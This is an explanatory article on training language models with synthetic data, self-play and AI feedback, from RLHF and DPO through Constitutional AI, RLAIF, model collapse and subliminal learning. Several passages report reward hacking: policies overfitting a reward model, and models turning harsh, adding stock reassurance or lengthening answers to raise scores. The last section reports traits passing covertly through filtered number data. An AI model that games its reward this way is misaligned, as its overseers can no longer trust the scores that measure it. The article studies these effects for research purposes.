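# Self-play and synthetic data in language model alignment, and how self-evaluation drifts

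## Why models are trained on their own outputs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a stretch of text, and it writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can continue documents well but answers questions badly. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

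In this branch of research, alignment means further training that moves a model towards the responses a particular group of people wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT models as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

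Judgments from such people are expensive, so developers have given more and more of the work to models. A model can write practice questions, answer them and grade the answers. Synthetic data are the prompts, responses and labels that a model produces. Self-play is training in which a model's opponent, partner or task-setter is a copy or an earlier version of itself. Both methods reduce the need for human labour, but they can also train a model on its own mistakes.

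### Learning from human preferences

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and InstructGPT is the usual example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

The first was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them token by token, much as it had learned from ordinary text. This took about 13,000 prompts.

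For the second stage contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons each time, over 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

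$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward function $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

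In the third stage the language model itself changes. The literature calls it the policy at this point, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

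The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model from the supervised stage. The KL divergence measures how much more probable the policy's responses are under the policy than under the reference model, as a logarithm averaged over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The reward model's scores are unreliable on text far from what labelers saw, and optimization favours responses whose scores are too high.

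The method worked well by the labelers' own standard, since they preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the labels were noisy, with two labelers from the training group agreeing only 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would.

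### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run that samples constantly from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both. The RLHF objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

which takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and is too expensive to estimate in practice. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, so that $\rho^*(x,y)$ belongs to $\pi^*$ and $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ to the policy in training. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \rho^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)]$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for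 the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that compares the policy directly with people's choices, the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

$y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y_w)$ is how many times more probable the winner has become since training began, and $\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the same for the loser. The difference of their logarithms measures how far the policy has moved towards the winner and away from the loser. The function $\sigma$ converts this difference, scaled by $\beta$, into a probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. The minus sign and logarithm make the loss small when this probability is close to one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. A small $\beta$ permits larger changes,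 because the policy must move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls to 0.626. Each update weights pairs by the size of the error, so pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order count more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

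DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. Lambert says researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. DPO's training pairs are also fixed in advance and often come from older or different models. Lambert gives this as one likely reason that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons he reviews. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) also argued that training on a fixed dataset explores too little, and proposed an iterative version of DPO for online settings.

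Each new pair of responses needs a new preference label. The DPO loss does not depend on who supplies the label, so a developer can use a model's judgment instead of a person's.

### Why human labels run short

The most obvious reason to train models on their own outputs is cost. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, reports more than a million human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. At Lambert's prices, a million labels would cost a million dollars or more from people and less than ten thousand dollars from a model.

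Human annotation can be slow even for teams that can afford it. According to Lambert, buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and a typical contract delivers its data over about six weeks, with the early batches partly lost to calibration. A team that finds out halfway through training that it needs different labels may have to go without them.

Preference labels also lose value as training changes the policy, because they compare kinds of responses it no longer writes. Figures in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the repeated improvement of chat models in production, are consistent with this. One of its reward models matched human choices in 74% of static chat comparisons from the newest batch in its training data. On later batches, reward models matched roughly 55–60%, where guessing would give 50%. For interactive chats, the same model scored 67% on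 its newest training batch, and accuracy on later batches was 50–55%. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that each batch holds fairly distinct preference patterns. The figures show that labels lose value but not why, since new prompts, a different mix of users or familiarity with the batch could produce such a gap as easily as a better policy could.

Better models make judging harder. *Llama 2* reports that the share of pairs annotators marked as negligibly different or unsure rose steeply from batch to batch, because stronger models were supplying both responses. Such a label costs as much as any other but carries less information. In a survey of alignment data in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) reports that agreement between raters is often too low in complex reasoning and coding. This limits what any reward model can learn from their labels. Adding raters can settle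 a close call between two good summaries, but it helps little when hardly any of them can tell a sound proof from a flawed one.

Human labels are still used, however. Lambert judges that model-written responses have largely replaced human-written ones for supervised fine-tuning, except on the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, he reports that academic work gets comparable results from synthetic and human labels, but the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

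### The loop in four steps

Ouyang and colleagues noted that a developer can repeat the comparison and reinforcement stages indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy each time. Iterated DPO and the methods that don't use labelers follow the same basic loop. The policy at the start of round $t$ is written $\pi_t$.

1. Obtain a set of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from $\pi_t$.
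3. Score the responses, by numbers, a ranking or a choice of winner.
4. Update $\pi_t$ on the scored responses to get $\pi_{t+1}$, and begin again.

Human information can enter at every step, and at every step something can replace it.

InstructGPT's contractors wrote the first prompts because users of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions; later prompts came from customers. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), people wrote 175 seed tasks, and the model generated new tasks from these. The paper stresses that more varied seeds lead the model to generate more varied and better tasks, so the choice of seeds shapes a much larger dataset.

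People write the responses for supervised fine-tuning, and the policy generates them inside the training loop. A developer can also take responses from a stronger model. According to Song, these are good and require less computation, but the policy would rarely write them, so it gets feedback on text unlike its own. Using the policy's own samples removes that mismatch but takes more computation and produces some poor responses.

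Scoring has the widest range of substitutes for human work. People can rank the responses, or a reward model can predict how people would rate them. An answer key can be used to check arithmetic, and a program can be run to see whether it works. Where no such check exists, a language model can be prompted to score or compare responses. This model, called a judge, may be a different model or the policy itself.

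Human information enters the update through the reference model. If the reference learned from human demonstrations, the penalty for moving away from it pulls the policy back towards them in every round. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning stage, which greatly reduced the drops in performance they had seen on public language benchmarks. Lambert mentions an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint as another possible reference. If a developer resets the reference to the latest policy each round, the penalty restrains the change within each round but doesn't limit the total change over many rounds.

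*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) compares several loops by their source of supervision. Majority vote, which treats the most common answer among many samples as correct, is not in the comparison but can be classified the same way.

| Method | Prompts | What decides which responses to learn from | Information from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
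| *Self-Instruct* | New, from seed tasks | Fixed filtering rules | Seed tasks and the rules |
| Iterative DPO with an external reward model | Given | The reward model's scores | The preferences behind the reward model |
| SPIN | Given | The dataset's response always beats the model's | The dataset's responses, in every round |
| Self-rewarding | New, from the model | The policy, acting as judge | Scoring examples, before the first round |
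| Majority vote | Given | The commonest answer | The questions |

### Fewer labels and no outside information

Every row of the table has an entry in the last column. The claim that a loop uses no outside information is much stronger than the claim that it uses fewer human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement stage ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, but its rewards came from a model fitted to human rankings, so people's preferences still governed every update. A loop that runs programs against tests may involve no labeler and still learn from the test results, which the model cannot change by writing persuasively. Wu and colleagues describe their method, SGALM, as free of external dependency. It needs no external reward model, but it compares generated text with real examples in every round.

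The number of labels determines much of a training loop's cost. The loop's ability to correct itself depends more on whether the scoring step includes a grounded signal, which is feedback fixed by something outside the model, such as human labels, program execution or a source document. A reward model that is never retrained is only partly grounded. It was trained on human comparisons, but its scores keep the policy aligned with human judgment only while the policy writes text similar to what those people compared.

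### Drift and reward hacking

When a model trains on outputs it has scored itself, errors in its scoring can change how it scores the next round, and the errors grow. This is bias accumulation. Drift is the growing gap between the model's outputs and what people prefer. Human feedback, reference answers and external measurements provide a grounded signal because they don't depend on the model's own judgment. Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without a rise in the quality it is meant to measure.

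A model used as a judge in training might favour long answers. If it picks the longer response each time, the policy learns to write at length. When the policy and judge are the same network, these judgments also change the model that judges the next round. Wu and colleagues attribute bias accumulation and drift to self-evaluation without grounding, though they make this claim to motivate their own method.

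Reward hacking can occur even when a separate model scores the outputs. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score from that reward model no longer carried over to its score from the other.

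Model-generated labels have a different kind of error from human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise from many labelers tends to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A model judge's bias toward long answers is consistent, so training on more of its labels only reinforces that bias in the policy.

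## Training data and feedback written by models

Researchers handed the steps of the alignment loop to models one at a time. In a single month of 2022, one group had a model write its own practice tasks, and another had a model supply more than half of the preference labels for an assistant. By 2025 a single model could write the prompts, responses and judgments for a whole round of training. Each of these methods still used some human input, often at a step that the method's name doesn't suggest.

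### Tasks grown from seed examples

*Self-Instruct* turns a pre-trained model into one that follows instructions. It started with 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example, and used GPT-3 to expand this pool in four steps.

1. GPT-3 reads eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and continues the list with new ones.
2. A second prompt has it sort the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and everything else.
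3. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction. It normally writes the input and then the output, but for classification it picks the answer first and writes an input to fit.
4. A program filters the results, and the surviving instructions join the pool.

The reversed order in the third step corrects a bias. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a task on detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced correct sentences, so nearly every example had the same label.

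The filter adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures similarity by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The program also removes instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that repeat their inputs, and examples that have the same input but different outputs. None of these rules checks whether an answer is correct.

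The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were sound in 54%.

Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its answers' overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on a 100-point scale, across 119 unseen tasks from a public benchmark. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 everyday instructions and graded the models' answers themselves. When they counted answers with minor flaws as acceptable, the fine-tuned model came within 5 percentage points of that InstructGPT model.

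Data with so many wrong answers can help because a wrong answer in the right format can still teach GPT-3 the format. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Two further results fit this explanation. Human ratings almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, so adding more data of the same quality did little. Replacing the outputs with better ones from a stronger InstructGPT model helped more, raising performance by 10%.

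*Self-Instruct* trains the model once, after all the data has been generated. New instructions go back into the prompts, but GPT-3's weights stay fixed during generation, so its mistakes cannot change the model that produces the data. The paper still warns that the procedure could amplify social stereotypes, and that it may mostly help with kinds of task that are common in the pre-training text.

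### Written principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model's judgments as well as its text. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier method had relied on crowdworkers to label harmful responses. The new one replaced those labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

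In the supervised stage, the researchers gave prompts designed to provoke harmful answers to an assistant that RLHF had trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended a made-up app. The researchers then prompted it to identify what was harmful in that answer, and it wrote that hacking a network invades privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. The researchers sampled four critiques and revisions for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then trained a pre-trained model to give the revised answers directly, with no critique or principle in its prompt. Including ordinary helpful answers in the training data kept the model useful for other requests.

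Bai and colleagues found that many of the model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the first answers. For large models, revising without a critique worked about as well as revising with one.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers used the probability it gave to each option as the label, so the labels reflected how close each comparison was. They trained a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure.

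These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it settled on one option, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got their best results by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without a limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The claim that the method uses no human labels identifying harmful outputs is correct for these training stages. People still supplied a good deal.

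| Human input | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | Training the reward model |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | Both stages |
| Principles | 16 for revision, 16 for comparison | Critiques, revisions and AI labels |
| Worked examples | A small set | Showing the models how to critique, revise and label |
| Comparisons of finished models | About 18,400 | Evaluation |

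A model wrote another 140,335 harmful prompts, bringing the total to 182,831, and each prompt received one AI label. AI labels made up 57% of the reward model's comparisons. Human preferences also shaped the assistant that wrote the first answers, which had been trained with RLHF to be helpful. In the version with step-by-step reasoning, that assistant was also the feedback model, so human feedback had already influenced its judgments.

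Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and nearly as helpful. But these workers had instructions to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an equally harmless one that evades the question. The workers who had earlier supplied the harm labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from AI feedback itself. AI feedback is also easier to update when a policy changes, because a developer can rewrite a principle and generate new labels, whereas old human labels become obsolete.

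Training for too long produced reward hacking. Some models became overly harsh, and some added stock reassurance to most answers to provocative prompts, telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the behaviour. The correction depended on people reading the outputs and noticing the problems.

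### AI feedback against human feedback

*Constitutional AI* mixed human and AI labels, so it couldn't show how well AI labels would do alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with the original human labels and one with labels from a language model, and then trained a policy against each. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

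The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a general model that had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models used the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS. For each pair of responses, the labeler gave probabilities for "1" and "2" as the better response. Because the order of the responses affected its choice, it judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers averaged the results.

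Human evaluators then compared the policies with each other and with a baseline that had received only supervised training.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback here are not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately, since many were equally safe. They judged 88% of responses harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Both kinds of training made responses longer, but both trained models still beat the baseline after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

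The result is stronger evidence than a test in which one language model rates another's output, because people did the final judging. Its scope is narrower than the title may suggest, since two policies can win equally often and make different mistakes. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they found that the human-feedback policy invented plausible details in some cases where the AI-feedback policy did not, and that the AI-feedback policy wrote less fluently, though a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference. On another dataset of human preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length. Combining the two kinds of feedback did no better than human feedback alone.

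The labeler's accuracy depended heavily on its size. PaLM 2 Large agreed with human preferences between summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for XS. Lee and colleagues compared the 78.0% figure with an estimated 73–77% agreement between human annotators. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

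Even the weakest labeler, XS, was useful. Evaluators preferred a summarization policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time. The large labeler's policy was preferred 71% of the time, which was not a significant difference. A reward model fitted to thousands of labels can average out random errors, but not a consistent bias. Lee and colleagues warn that policies may amplify the labeler's biases, and recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.

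They also tested a version without a reward model. The labeler rates each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the score is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x),$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the labeler gives a 50% chance each to 7 and 8, the score before rescaling is 7.5. This avoids a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. In the dialogue test the labeler and the starting policy were the same model, which makes it a genuine case of a model improving with its own feedback. The labeler stayed frozen while the policy trained, however, so nothing that the policy learned could affect the scoring.

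### One model for prompts, responses and judgments

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since their models are old and researchers have automated much more of the loop. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one model for every step in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*. Their method is called Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO). The model receives a short description of a person and writes a question that person might ask, then writes two answers and picks the better one. By default, the researchers trained the model on 60,000 of these comparisons for a single pass.

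For the update they used SimPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the preferred response should lead the rejected one. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss has no reference model, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

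The phrase "fully self-synthetic" describes only the new training data. Yin and colleagues began with Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Anything the models had learned about what makes a good answer came from that earlier training. The descriptions of people came from Persona Hub, a collection built automatically from web data. Without these descriptions, 45.7% of the model's questions were repeats, compared with 0.7% with them.

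On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma's win rate rose from 38.1% to 66.0%. Its win rate corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers rose from 51.1% to 69.2%. Llama improved less, from 22.9% to 33.3% on the corrected measure. Gemma's average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, from 74.28 to 74.41. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell by two points.

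Yin and colleagues then kept training Gemma but changed the judge that chose between the two answers. These runs used 10,000 questions, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger model from another developer, did the evaluation.

| Source of the choice | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Random choice | 8.8% | not reported |
| Always the shorter answer | 3.3% | not reported |
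| ArmoRM, a separate reward model | 41.4% | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemma itself | 74.0% | 70.3% |

The results depended heavily on the quality of the judge. Answers written by Llama and judged by Gemma worked almost as well as Gemma's own answers (72.7%), while Gemma's answers judged by Llama lowered the model's plain win rate. Random choices lowered the win rate substantially. They carry no information about quality, so a harmless update rule would have left the win rate roughly unchanged.

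Yin and colleagues conclude that Gemma's own feedback was the best. It did produce the highest plain win rate, but GPT-4o-mini's feedback did slightly better after correcting for length. In a second round, the plain win rate rose from 74.1% to 86.5%, while the length-corrected rate rose by less than four points, to 74.1%. Much of the second round's apparent progress may therefore reflect longer answers.

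Large gains also appeared when three other language models served as evaluators, so the result was not a quirk of one evaluator. The gains could still reflect preferences that language models share, since no people took part in the chat evaluations. The plain win rate levelled off after 10,000 examples, so adding more data helped little.

### How repetition loses rare content

A single round of generated data can be useful even when it's flawed. Repeated rounds raise a different problem, even when no one's judgment is biased. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", the loss of rare content when each model is trained on the output of the one before. Some papers use the same term for a separate failure, a sudden fall in accuracy during reinforcement learning.

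The basic cause is sampling. A finite dataset leaves some rare things out by chance, and a model that learns only from that dataset has no way to recover them. A constructed example makes the speed of the loss visible. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents includes 1,000 rare topics with one document each. A model learns the share of every topic perfectly and writes 100,000 new documents, and the next model learns from those alone. The chance that a given rare topic appears in none of them is

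$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

About 370 of the 1,000 topics disappear in the first round. The rest survive, some with two or three documents, and go through the same random draw in the next round.

| Rounds | Rare topics lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The average share of a rare topic stays the same throughout, because some topics gain by chance what others lose. Measuring the total amount of rare material would therefore not reveal the loss, even after most of the rare topics had disappeared. Larger samples slow the loss of any particular topic, but language has a long tail, and some topics will always be rare enough to disappear.

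Real models make the problem worse because they learn the shares imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues identify two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and its training procedure may fail to find the best fit. The next model inherits both kinds of error.

Unlike the model in this example, a model in an alignment loop normally keeps its weights from round to round, so it can retain a topic from pre-training even if no fine-tuning example mentions it. A penalty for moving away from a reference model also helps. But the prompts and responses in alignment rounds tend to cover a narrower range than the original text. The repeated questions that Gemma wrote without descriptions of people show how little variety a model may produce when nothing in the prompt forces it. *Self-Instruct* counters this tendency with a filter that excludes instructions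 too similar to ones already in the pool.

### Keeping the earlier data

The example assumes that each generation of documents replaces the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this replacement causes most of the harm. If developers keep the real data and add each generated batch to it, the error stays below a fixed bound however many rounds they run.

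The simplest case is a model that estimates one number, an average. Suppose that the average of a batch of real data has an error with variance $v$. The model generates a new batch around its estimate $m_{t-1}$, and this batch adds a fresh sampling error $\varepsilon_t$, also with variance $v$. If the new batch replaces the old data, the next estimate is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

and after $t$ rounds the variance of the error is $tv$. It grows without limit.

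If the new batch joins the old ones, it makes up only one part in $t$ of the pool. The pool's earlier contents still average $m_{t-1}$, so

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{t}, \qquad \text{variance} = v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v.$$

After ten rounds, the variance is $10v$ if new data replace the old and $1.55v$ if they are added to the old. After a hundred rounds, it is $100v$ and about $1.63v$. When data accumulate, each new error has less effect because each round's data are a smaller share of the total.

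The bound has a price, since the training set grows with every round. It also covers only errors that are as likely to go one way as the other. Suppose that every generated batch is shifted by the same amount $b$ because the generator or judge slightly favours, say, longer answers. With replacement, the estimate is off by $9b$ after ten rounds. With accumulation the shift is

$$b\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 1.9\,b.$$

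This is much smaller, but the sum has no upper limit. After a hundred rounds it is about $4.2b$, and it keeps rising slowly. The share of real data in the pool shrinks, so the pull back towards the truth gets weaker.

A constant share of real data does limit the shift. If half of every training set is real, the shift settles at $b$, and if a tenth is real, it settles at $9b$. These figures come from a toy calculation with a single number, and a language model has far more to get right. But they show why saying that real data was kept doesn't fully describe a safeguard, since its effect also depends on the proportion of real data and the kind of error it has to correct.

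### What selection changes

Alignment pipelines usually train only on the model responses that a person, a reward model or a judge prefers. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from selected outputs of the previous one.

Suppose that a chooser looks at a large number of samples and picks one, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a reward $r$. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen samples:

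$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, where $p_0$ is the starting model. This is the exact RLHF solution with $p_0$ as the reference model and $\beta = 1/t$. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, even though no setting changes.

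Selection can preserve rare content that plain resampling would lose. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of a model's output and the chooser rates it one point above everything else, its share rises to about 60% after five rounds. If the chooser rates it one point below everything else, its share falls to about 0.007% over the same period. With selection, the chooser's preferences quickly determine which rare topics survive, rather than chance as in plain resampling.

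The average reward rises and the variety of rewards shrinks, until nearly all outputs are of the kind that earns the highest reward. This is the intended result if the reward measures what people want, but any error in the reward is reinforced in the same way. The formula has no term for true quality, so a point of reward for needless length has as much influence as a point for accuracy.

Real data also restrain this process. Suppose that two kinds of answer are equally common at first, and the chooser rates one of them a point higher. With selected data alone, the favoured kind reaches 99% of answers in five rounds. If half of each training set consists of real examples divided equally between the two kinds, the favoured kind settles at about 67%, because the real examples keep reintroducing the other kind.

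According to Song, alignment objectives often put too much weight on a narrow set of preferred responses, which makes models less diverse and less creative. Developers can counter this when they choose training examples by using DivPO, a method in Song's survey that keeps responses that are both rare and of high quality. Another method in the survey, Verbalized Sampling, prompts the model for several plausible answers along with their likelihoods. Both methods still need a way to tell valuable rare answers from bad ones.

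### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering and selection act on a text's visible content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and test when the effect occurs.

In one experiment, researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A second model, the student, starts from the same base model and learns only from the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

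According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Results were much less consistent with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nief and colleagues investigated why, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B.

They traced much of the variation to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition to it,

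$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks. In one series the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the untrained student mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it.

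The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's question. At rank 8, a student trained with a prompt introducing it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only about 1% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. When both training and testing used the Qwen prompt, most of the effect came from the LoRA changes applied at the word "Qwen". The student seems to have tied the teacher's preference to words that appeared in every training example.

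Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. Their evidence supports this for the open-weight models they tested. It applies less to the strongest original results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. The tests also counted only the exact name of the animal, so they missed near matches such as "wolverine", a frequent answer from students of the teacher that preferred wolves.

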